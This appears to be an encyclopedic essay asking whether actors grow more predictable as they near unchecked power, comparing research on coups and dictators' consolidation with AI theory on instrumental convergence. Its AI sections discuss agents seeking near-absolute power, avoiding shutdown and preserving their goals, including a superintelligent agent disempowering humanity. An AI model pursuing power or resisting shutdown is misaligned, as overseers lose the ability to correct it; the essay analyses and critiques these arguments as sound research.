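# Does Behavior Become More Predictable as an Actor Approaches Unchecked Power?

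## What unchecked power and predictable behavior mean

Unchecked power is a position in which no other actor can remove the holder or block the holder's decisions. Political scientists have long studied how rulers approach it through coups, purges and the gradual takeover of armies and parties. Since the late 2000s, AI theorists have asked whether a sufficiently capable AI system would try to reach such a position. It matters to both groups whether an actor becomes easier or harder to predict as it gets closer to unchecked power.

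Predictability matters because observers rarely know what a powerful actor wants. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) notes that coup leaders almost always present their goals as democracy and freedom, whatever their real goals are. If actors near total control behave alike regardless of their aims, an observer can prepare without knowing those aims. A legislature could watch the same few appointments under any president, and an AI developer could watch for the same few warning signs in any system. If they don't behave alike, a defense built around the usual pattern will fail against an actor who departs from it, possibly when nobody can repair the mistake.

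In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists three ways to predict the behavior of a machine far more intelligent than people. An observer might trust that the designers gave it the goals they intended. If the designers copied it from a human mind, the observer might expect human motives. Or the observer might reason from instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake). Only this last method works for someone who knows almost nothing about the agent's goals. Bostrom expects it to work better the more intelligent the agent is, since a smarter agent is more likely to notice which means are useful. Whether it also works better the more power is within the agent's reach is a separate question.

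### Unchecked power as a matter of degree

No one has ever held completely unchecked power. Even a dominant ruler depends on guards who could change sides and has neighbors who could invade. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda name Idi Amin of Uganda in *Personalism in Dictatorships* among the dictators who gathered exceptional personal power, but the Tanzanian army drove him out in 1979. Time in office is also a poor guide to how unchecked a ruler is. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years without making any of the personal power grabs that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda looked for. Judging how unchecked a ruler is therefore requires asking who could remove the ruler, how easily those people could act together, and which decisions anyone could stop.

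Philosophers writing about AI sometimes use a stronger idea, absolute power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines it as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Tarsney treats this as an idealization and works mostly with a weaker version, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. An actor can have absolute power without having unchecked power, which depends on whether other actors can stop it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but none has unchecked power, because the others could object even though they don't. Conversely, a dictator whom nobody can overrule may still be unable to prevent a bad harvest, and so lack absolute power. An argument about absolute power therefore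 doesn't automatically apply to even the least constrained human rulers.

People try to gain or expand power in several ways. One is a coup, an illegal attempt by members of the elite or the military to remove the sitting ruler. Powell and Thyne count only open attempts, not plots or rumors, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They also exclude removals in which foreigners were the main actors, such as Amin's. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who pushed Mikhail Gorbachev aside for three days in 1991 failed. They admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to guessing what the plotters hoped to achieve.

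In a self-coup, a sitting leader breaks the law by moving rapidly against the institutions that limit the leader's power or term. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, distinguishes this from slower takeovers, in which a leader gathers power through small, half-legal steps. The categories overlap, and researchers disagree about which events belong in each.

Much of the slower work is consolidation, in which a sitting ruler takes power from the ruling coalition, the people who keep the ruler in office and could remove him or her by acting together. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models this relationship as a continuing conflict in which the dictator can use the office to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition can threaten a coup to deter this. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the coalition's threat is credible,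 and established once it no longer is. A successful coup often produces a contested ruler, because the officers who installed the new leader may still be able to remove him or her. Consolidation can turn a contested ruler into an established one, sometimes with the help of purges (the removal, imprisonment or killing of members of the elite or the officer corps).

### How researchers measure personal rule

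To study this across many countries, researchers need a measure that rises as a ruler escapes control. They usually measure personalism, the degree to which a ruler, rather than a party, army or other body, controls appointments, the security forces and policy. Earlier work by the political scientist Barbara Geddes assigned each regime a single type, such as military, party-based or personalist, for as long as it lasted, so it could not show a party dictatorship gradually coming under one person's control. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later built an index that can change from year to year under the same ruler. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe the index as based on eight observable items.

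Four concern the party and public offices:

- The ruler makes access to office depend on personal loyalty.
- The ruler created a new support party after taking power.
- The ruler controls appointments to the party's executive committee.
- The party has no executive committee, or the committee merely rubber-stamps the ruler's decisions.

The other four concern the security forces:

- The ruler personally controls the security apparatus.
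- The ruler promotes loyal officers or officers from the ruler's own group, or forces officers from other groups to retire.
- The ruler creates a paramilitary unit, a presidential guard or a new security force loyal to the ruler.
- The ruler imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, combines the answers using a two-parameter item response model, a technique also used to score exams. For each question, the model estimates how much personal power a ruler usually has when the answer is yes and how sharply the question separates rulers with more personal power from those with less. Each ruler gets a yearly score between 0 and 1, which is the level of personal power that best fits the pattern of answers.

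*An index of personal power* draws on ratings of how corrupt the executive is and how far it obeys the courts. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) uses six measures of personalism side by side and defines personalist rule broadly enough to include power held by a small elite. Such an elite may still be able to remove one of its own members, so a regime can count as personalist under this definition even when its leader is at risk of removal.

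The Geddes, Wright and Frantz index comes closer to measuring unchecked power, but it covers checks inside the regime and has no item for a hostile neighbor, the check that ended Amin's rule. Several of its items are also moves that rulers make to gain power, so researchers who use it to study those moves risk finding a pattern that comes from how the index is built.

### Four things one might predict

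"Predictable" is too vague unless we specify what is being predicted. An observer of a would-be strongman might want to predict four things: the *steps* he takes toward control, such as replacing the generals with friends; the *moment* of a seizure, meaning the month or at least the year in which the tanks move or the parliament closes; the *outcome*, meaning whether the attempt works; and the *use* of power afterwards, such as war or peace, terror or reform, or one economic policy or another.

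An actor can be easy to predict on one of these and hard to predict on another. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he cannot guess the moves former world chess champion Garry Kasparov will make against a lesser grandmaster, but can predict with some confidence that Kasparov will win. He can predict this because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes Kasparov is good enough to do it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be confident of arriving there without being able to predict any of the turns.

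In a coup, by contrast, the action can be easier to predict than the outcome. Someone who learns that soldiers are surrounding the palace knows what is being attempted and when, but still knows very little about whether it will succeed. Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

Correctly predicting the steps a leader takes to consolidate power also does little to help an observer predict what follows. In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's account, Mao Zedong and Joseph Momoh of Sierra Leone both appointed loyal officers first and later took personal control of the security apparatus. Mao waited about fifteen years between the two steps, and Momoh about two. Two years after the second step, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution. Momoh agreed to a multiparty constitution and then lost power to a group of junior officers in 1992.

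### Putting a number on predictability

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about which of several things will happen. To calculate it, the observer lists the possible events, gives each a probability *p*, and applies the formula

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the events. The answer comes in bits, and zero bits means certainty.

Suppose a new ruler has four possible first moves: appoint loyalists, purge officers, create a private guard or found a party. If all four are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25 and contributes 0.5 bits, so H is 2 bits. This equals the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one move out of four. Now suppose rulers appoint loyalists 85% of the time and make each of the other moves 5% of the time. The likely move contributes about 0.20 bits and the three unlikely ones about 0.22 each, for a total of about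 0.85 bits (the match with 85% is a coincidence). Rulers are far more predictable in the second case, though 5% of them still start with a purge.

Entropy depends on how finely the observer divides up the options. If each of the four moves is split into two equally likely versions, say a public one and a secret one, entropy rises by exactly one bit even though the ruler hasn't changed. Comparisons between weak and strong rulers therefore only make sense if the same list of options is used for both.

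A low-entropy forecast can still be wrong. One way to check a forecast is to score it by its surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the observer gave to the event that happened. If rulers choose evenly among the four moves, an observer who uses the 85-5-5-5 forecast has an average surprise of about 3.3 bits, compared with 2 bits for an observer who gives each move a 25% chance.

### Judging a forecast against the base rate

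A model can be right about coup attempts 95% of the time and still have learned nothing beyond the base rate. The base rate of an event is how often it happens across comparable cases, before anyone looks at the details of a particular case. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts over 61 years, or about seven and a half a year worldwide. Assuming roughly 140 independent states in an average year of that period, a forecaster who always answered "no coup attempt here this year" would have been right about 95% of the time.

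About half of coup attempts succeed, so a forecaster who correctly predicted 70% of outcomes would have real knowledge. Easily available facts don't provide much of it. For example, Asia had the highest success rate of any region in Powell and Thyne's data, at 55.9%, but knowing that an attempt took place in Asia lowers the entropy of its outcome only from 1.00 to 0.99 bits.

The same test applies to claims about power itself. Suppose 85% of rulers begin by appointing loyalists, both among those close to unchecked power and among those who are weak and closely watched. The rulers close to unchecked power are then predictable, but knowing that they are close to it doesn't improve the forecast, because the pattern holds for rulers in general. Testing whether power makes behavior more predictable requires comparing the entropy for actors far from unchecked power with the entropy for actors close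 to it, separately for steps, moments, outcomes and uses.

Theorists have given three main answers to whether actors become more predictable as they approach unchecked power. The first is that near-total power serves almost any final goal, so actors with very different aims will pursue it once it is within reach, and their behavior will be easiest to predict then. The second is that rulers act alike because other people can overthrow them, and the need to survive leaves them few safe choices. The third is that a ruler nobody can stop is free to act on private wishes, beliefs and mistakes, which outsiders find much harder to predict.

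## The case that near-total power attracts actors with almost any goal

The idea that actors become predictable when total power is within reach comes mainly from AI theory. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. He said a system with a goal will tend to model its own workings and improve itself. If it can improve itself, it will also tend to clarify its goals and turn them into a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the system values it. He warned that even a system with a harmless goal could do harm.

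Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. But a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips will both do better if they survive, keep their present goals, think more clearly, and have more technology and resources.

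Survival, technology and resources all widen the range of things an agent can bring about, so later writers have grouped them together as forms of power. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved theorems about agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains how the proofs work before criticizing them. The proofs compare moves across all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. If one move makes available a relabeled copy of everything another move does, and more, it is the best move under at least as many shufflings. Modelers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never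 leave, so shutdown tends to be best under fewer shufflings than the alternatives. Suppose an agent can either switch off or settle permanently in one of three other states. If the four rewards all differ, switching off is best in only the quarter of shufflings that give the "off" state the highest reward.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that later work extended these results to some agents that don't act optimally and to agents that learn their goals. But the theorems still assume that agents add up rewards over time, and the theorems also depend on substantial assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Tarsney looked for a version that assumes less.

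### Tarsney's model of an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses which branch to follow, at others the branch is random, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice point. Because some branches are random, a strategy usually leads to a *lottery*, a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with more lotteries to choose among has more influence over what happens.

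Suppose a government will build one new port, in the east, the west or the south. The three sites are the outcomes, and a lottery gives each one a probability, such as 50% east, 30% west and 20% south. We can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one site, and the center gives each site one chance in three. An official with no influence over the decision has only a single point available, while an influential official can choose among points that cover an area.

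The official maximizes expected utility, which means scoring each site between 0 and 1, weighting each score by the site's probability, and choosing the lottery with the highest total. An observer doesn't know the scores, so Tarsney treats them as random draws that meet three conditions:

- *Symmetric*: any set of scores is just as likely as the same scores shuffled among the sites, so the observer has no reason to think that the official favors one site over another.
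- *Regular*: every region of possible scores has some probability, however small, so the observer rules nothing out.
- *Almost surely non-uniform*: the probability that the official is indifferent among all three sites is zero.

Tarsney defines three degrees of convergence for a ranking of positions by power. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution of scores that meets the three conditions. Absolute convergence leaves an observer with no uncertainty about the choice, but weak convergence is compatible with a coin toss, which leaves one bit of uncertainty.

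### Four ways to have more power

There is more than one way for a set of lotteries to be "larger" than another. Tarsney considers four.

| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to move away from each of them in any direction | Absolute |
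| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabeling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabeling the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose the official has a desk job with no influence, so each site has one chance in three. A new job would offer more power by inclusion, because the official could still leave the odds alone but could also shift ten percentage points from the west to the east. An official who prefers the east to the west takes the new job. One who prefers the west would never use the added option, so the jobs are equally good and the official picks at random. Ignoring exact ties between the two sites, the official takes the more powerful job 75% of the time, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the choice.

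If the new job instead lets the official shift ten points from any site to any other, it meets the stricter test of interiority. Every official who cares at all about the decision can then improve the odds, so every such official takes the job, even if getting it carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

Tarsney thinks these two definitions capture much of what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy or computing power may improve an agent's chances of achieving almost any goal, which is close to interiority, although no real resource helps with every goal.

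Real choices rarely fit either definition, because gaining one kind of influence usually means giving up some of another. The permuted definitions allow for this by ignoring which outcomes the agent can influence, but they also predict less. In Tarsney's example, applied to the port, one job fixes the probabilities at 1/2 east, 1/3 west and 1/6 south. A second job lets the official choose between 1/3 east and 1/2 west, or 1/6 east and 2/3 west, with the south at 1/6 either way. If we swap the labels "east" and "west", the second job includes everything in the first and adds an option. Yet an official who prefers the east takes the first job and one who prefers the west takes the second, so the extra option doesn't give the second job wider appeal.

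Permuted interiority does better, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose one job fixes the odds at 60% east, 20% west and 20% south. Another starts at 60% west, 20% east and 20% south, but lets the official shift ten percentage points between any two sites. If the official's scores for the sites are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the official picks the more flexible job about 58% of the time. That leaves an observer with 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the choice, almost as much as the 1 bit in a coin toss.

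### Why power can't rank every choice

The four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no ranking that covers every pair can be even weakly convergent unless we know something about the agent's goals beyond the three conditions.

The proof uses two kinds of influence that different agents rank differently. Suppose one job lets the official veto any one of the three sites, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. Another job lets the official favor one site, giving it a 60% chance and the others 20% each. An "easy to please" official, who scores two sites at 1 and the third at 0, prefers the veto because it guarantees a good site, for an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.8. A "hard to please" official, who scores one site at 1 and the others at 0, prefers to favor the best site, for an expected utility of 0.6 rather than 0.5.

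More generally, the official takes the veto if the second-best site is more than a third of the way up from the worst site to the best. Nearly all officials will therefore choose the veto in a population where nearly all are easy to please, while nearly all will choose to favor a site where nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can meet Tarsney's three conditions, so a ranking that puts either job on top will be wrong about one of them. To predict the choice, an observer needs to know how the official feels about second-best outcomes. Instrumental convergence was attractive mainly because it was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

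### When near-total power is within reach

Absolute power avoids this problem. An official who can choose the site can do anything that the veto or the favoring job allows, so neither the easy-to-please nor the hard-to-please official would do worse with that power. The hard-to-please official goes from 0.6 to 1. The easy-to-please official gains nothing over the veto, which was already worth 1. Tarsney therefore concludes that agents will like absolute power at least as much as any other position, and more than most. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

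The appeal of trying for such power depends on the odds of success. Suppose an official in the desk job can bid for complete control of the decision. If the bid succeeds, the port goes to the official's favorite site, and if it fails, to the least favorite. If the favorite scores 1 and the least favorite 0, the bid is worth its probability of success. Staying in the desk job is worth the average of the three sites' scores, which is between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the score of the second-favorite site. So every official who cares about the decision will bid if the chance of success is above two in three, and none will bid if it is below one in three.

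Between those odds, the choice depends on the official's goals. At a 50% chance of success, officials bid if their second-favorite site scores closer to the worst than to the best. If the scores of second-favorite sites are spread evenly between the worst and the best, half of the officials bid, and the observer faces one bit of uncertainty. In this example, behavior is least predictable at intermediate odds and becomes more predictable as total power comes within easy reach. It is also predictable when total power is out of reach, because nobody tries for it.

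The middle widens with more outcomes. With a hundred, it can stretch from a 1% to a 99% chance of success, since one agent might be happy with only one outcome and another with all but one. An agent's starting position matters too, since an easy-to-please official who already has a veto has no reason to risk anything for more control.

Tarsney draws a similar contrast between two possible futures. In the first, some AI agents have superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most of them will be tempted to seek it, unless they expect to do very well without it or stand to lose a great deal by trying. In the second, AI agents live among many rival powers, much as in today's world, and even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. In that world, Tarsney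 expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

Even where the argument is strongest, it applies only to acquiring power, not to using it. It also doesn't show when an actor will try to gain power, or which route the actor will take if several would work about equally well.

### Power that is useful to have but costly to seek

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from "power would be useful" to "agents will pursue it". Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway.

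Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
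- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs the last claim, while its defenders mostly give evidence for the weaker ones. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few seek control of the world, partly, he thinks, because most find the prospect unappealing.

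One common reply is that a superintelligent machine could gain power with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims the drawbacks will be minor is assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid. This seems right about moral drawbacks, but less so about the risk of failure. Greater ability can raise the chance of success whatever the agent wants, and in the port example that alone is enough to get every official to bid. But it doesn't remove an agent's objection to the bid itself.

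Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. Answering that would require well-supported assumptions about where the agent's utilities come from and what it stands to lose. He adds that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That may well be true, but a yes-or-no outcome is least predictable at 50/50, so the argument could justify many precautions without helping an observer predict what the agent will do.

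### Agents that care how they get there

The port official cares only about where the port goes. Real agents may also care about how that was decided, and Gallow thinks a realistic model has to allow for this. He calls a choice a "grand world" decision if its outcomes are described in enough detail to include what the agent did. "The port goes east" then splits into "the port goes east after I seized control" and "the port goes east and I left the decision to others", and an agent can prefer either one.

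Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, no amount of power lets an official who has seized control bring about the outcome in which he or she never seized it.

Gallow then asks what an agent with random desires would do. He assumes that the observer expects each possible world to satisfy the agent equally well, that the agent's actual satisfaction is as likely to exceed this level by any given amount as to fall short by the same amount, and that learning how well one world satisfies the agent reveals nothing about the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three acts in a grand world decision, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance. The observer's uncertainty is therefore at least 1.5 bits, compared with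 about 1.58 bits if all three acts were equally likely.

Choices made in stages are more predictable. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's prize, and so on. If there are ten prizes and the agent's scores for them are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize is the favorite one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day 90% of the time. Gallow and Tarsney both find that agents with unknown goals lean toward positions that leave them more to choose from later. Near-total power leaves an agent a great deal to choose from, so it may still be attractive even when agents care how they get it.

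But Gallow denies that a tendency to favor options that lead to more choices is the same as seeking power in the ordinary sense. Suppose an agent can choose certain survival, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires may well be more likely to play than to take the safe option. Removing rivals might also leave an agent with fewer decisions to make, since other people constantly force new ones on us.

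Gallow also finds that agents lean somewhat toward acts with more certain results, but it isn't clear whether this favors a takeover. Removing humans might make the future easier to foresee, but the result of the attempt could depend heavily on how humans respond.

An agent could also dislike seeking power. Tarsney admits that this possibility would prevent any goal from being absolutely convergent, because a strong enough aversion can outweigh any benefit. He suggests that the weaker kinds of convergence may survive. If we know nothing about an agent, a liking for power is as likely as an aversion to it. The two would roughly cancel out, and power's usefulness would then make the agent more likely to seek it than not. He doesn't work this out in detail, and it depends on our being as ignorant as the model assumes.

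### Whether real goals are anything like random

Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what a particular agent will do by counting possible goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers, or add blackmail and murder to the list until most ways of reassigning his values favored a crime. This wouldn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values weren't assigned at random.

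Thorstad also shows that the answer can depend on how we count the outcomes. In Turner's model, most shufflings of the rewards favor avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favor going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to the agent's behavior, which also undermines the original argument that agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

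The Dreamland problem is less serious for Tarsney's claim about absolute power than for estimates of how likely an agent is to bid for it. An agent that can bring about any outcome can also choose to count sheep, so adding harmless outcomes to the list doesn't make any other position better than absolute power. But a designer can keep the agent from bidding by making the alternative good enough by the agent's standards, though the designer has to know something about the agent's goals to do that.

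Developers have only partial control over an AI system's goals. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to value collecting the keys. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that training may often leave systems with slightly wrong goals, but argues that a catastrophe would require far more. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to take over the world. He also expects broader training to make large errors rarer.

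Tarsney takes no position on how close real AI goals will be to random. He says those goals could make agents predictably uninterested in power, or could be good enough that any power the agents gained would be harmless. So the disagreement over whether AI will seek power is largely about training, which the theorems don't cover. Experiments on actual models bear on it more directly.

### Agents that change their goals along the way

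Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change. This matters because power can take years to win, and an agent has less reason to pursue it if its goals will have changed by then. Bostrom argued that agents will protect their current goals, since an agent that wants paperclips, for example, will probably make fewer of them if it stops wanting them.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can drop a goal without ever violating means-rationality.

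Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day without pressing the button, and by the second day she no longer cares about the wall. Southan and colleagues argue that she was never irrational, because she worked toward the goal for as long as she had it.

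A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent it. Southan answers that keeping a goal is usually useful and can be rational, but that means-rationality doesn't require it. He also says the argument isn't a prediction about what agents will do.

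The critic seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals, as the agents in Tarsney's model do. For forecasting, how often agents will keep a goal also matters more than whether they are required to. Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will certainly take the first prize. If its scores for the three possible results are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three, because keeping them lets it choose the better of two results and changing them leaves only one. That tendency is real, but a long campaign for power is harder to predict than a single grab because it may give an agent many chances to change its goals.

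## The case that rulers act alike because they can be overthrown

Political scientists usually explain why rulers act alike by pointing out that nearly all of them depend on generals, ministers or party officials who could overthrow them. A ruler who wants to build socialism and one who wants to get rich both have to prevent their own overthrow, and they have a limited number of ways to do it. An observer can therefore predict a good deal of their behavior without knowing their final goals.

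Aristotle gave an early version of this argument in Book V of the *Politics*, listing the methods tyrants traditionally used to keep power. They got rid of outstanding men, banned clubs and shared meals, employed spies, set friends against each other, and kept their subjects poor and busy. They also started wars so that people would feel the need for a leader. Aristotle thought tyrants did all this to leave their subjects timid, distrustful of each other and unable to act. He added that a tyrant especially distrusts his friends because, although many people want to overthrow him, his friends are best placed to do it.

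In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) reason similarly about modern dictators. They survey models that explain why dictators give loyalists jobs that call for competence, restrict the press even though this makes their own officials perform worse, rig elections, purge associates and repress citizens. All of these practices have drawbacks, which dictators in the models accept in order to stay in power.

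### How dictators lose office

Dictators have good reason to fear their allies. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 leaders whose fate he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings toppled 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

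The 68% is a share of irregular exits, not of all dictators. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016) reports that roughly two-thirds of all dictators in the same data left by nonconstitutional means, so insiders removed a little under half of all dictators. The median dictator lasted three and a half years, and about one in ten lasted 20 years or longer.

If we know only that a dictator fell irregularly, these figures leave about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which of the five causes was responsible, compared with 2.3 bits if all five were equally common. We can't use them to predict when a dictator will fall. They show that fear of insiders would be reasonable, but they don't prove that it drives dictators' behavior.

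### Svolik's model of power sharing

In Svolik's model, a ruler can't govern alone and so agrees to share power with allies. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, for example, he relied on a coalition that his father had assembled from old comrades, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party. But no court can enforce an agreement to share power, and the ruler can use the office to take more than the agreed share, perhaps by giving a friend a command that should have gone to an ally's candidate.

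The allies' threat to replace the ruler doesn't always deter power grabs, because the allies often can't see what the ruler is doing and can't be sure a rebellion would succeed. They may miss a small power grab, or notice it and decide that fighting it isn't worth the risk. Each unpunished grab strengthens the ruler and weakens the allies, which makes the next one safer for the ruler.

An example with invented numbers shows how a deterrent can disappear. Suppose the allies have nothing to gain from rebelling while the ruler keeps to the agreement. Once the ruler breaks it, they gain 10 if a rebellion succeeds and lose 20 if it fails, compared with doing nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, rebelling is worth

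10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

Suppose the allies' chance of success starts at 0.80, which makes rebelling worth 4. They would then punish any grab they noticed. The ruler makes a small one that they miss, which lowers their chance of success to 0.75 and the value of rebelling to 2.5. A second unnoticed grab lowers the chance to 0.70 and the value to 1. After a third, the chance is 0.65 and rebelling is worth −0.5, so the ruler can make the fourth grab openly.

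These allies are shortsighted because they ignore what they will lose once they can no longer threaten the ruler. If they put that loss at 5, they would rebel whenever the chance of success was above one-half, and the ruler would have to get away with six grabs instead of three. If each grab had a 70% chance of going unnoticed, three in a row would go unnoticed about 34% of the time, and six in a row about 12%.

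This fits Svolik's expectation that personal autocracy will be rare but will emerge in all kinds of dictatorships. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) describes how Joseph Stalin started as a minor figure among better-known revolutionaries, gradually defeated his rivals, and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority. According to McGovern, Stalin moved first against Leon Trotsky's left wing of the Communist Party, then against Nikolai Bukharin's right wing, and finally against many of the old revolutionaries.

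Svolik finds his distinction between contested and established autocrats in Machiavelli, who wrote that the king of France couldn't take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, while the Turkish sultan's ministers were his slaves. Historians make a similar distinction between Stalin before and after the purges, and between Mao before 1958, when he listened to other interests in the system, and Mao later, when he overrode them.

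Svolik also expects the two kinds of ruler to lose office in different ways. Contested autocrats are in danger from their allies, but established ones should leave for reasons that have little to do with their inner circle. Among established autocrats, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

### When the strongest person loses

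Allies can sometimes remove someone who is stronger than any of them. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) explains this with a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. Four people with power of 3, 4, 5 and 10 divide a prize in proportion to their power. Any group with more combined power than the others can eliminate them, but its members can't promise not to turn on each other afterwards.

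The person with 10 is stronger than any two of the others combined, so anyone who joins him in a group of three can expect him to eliminate them next. The three weaker people have 12 between them, enough to eliminate him. They can then trust each other up to a point, because none of them could beat the other two alone, and no two will join against the third, since the weaker of the pair would be eliminated next. The strongest person therefore loses. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare him to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whose colleagues eliminated him after Stalin's death.

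Now add a fifth person with power of 20, who stands for Stalin. The other four have 22 between them, so together they could remove him. But the person with 10 won't join in, because he would be the next victim, and the other three are too weak without him, so Stalin is safe.

The model uses the distribution of power and a shared wish for a larger part of the prize to predict who will fall, regardless of what anyone plans to do with the winnings. The outcome also depends on who can trust whom, which outsiders may find hard to judge. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that elites who lack cohesion can be unable to check a dictator even where power is widely shared.

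### How many people a ruler has to satisfy

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed selectorate theory in 2003 to explain how leaders in any political system keep their supporters. The *selectorate* is everyone who could join a leader's support base. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the winning coalition is about half of the selectorate, while in a personal autocracy it is a tiny fraction.

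Gehlbach and colleagues present a simplified version. Suppose a government has revenue of $100 million, a selectorate of 1,000 people and a winning coalition of 100. A challenger could offer 100 people $1 million each. But a challenger who wins may replace some of those supporters with people they like better, so anyone who defects has only a 10% chance of being in the final coalition, which makes the offer worth $100,000. The incumbent can match it by paying each of the 100 coalition members $100,000, or $10 million in total, and keep the other $90 million.

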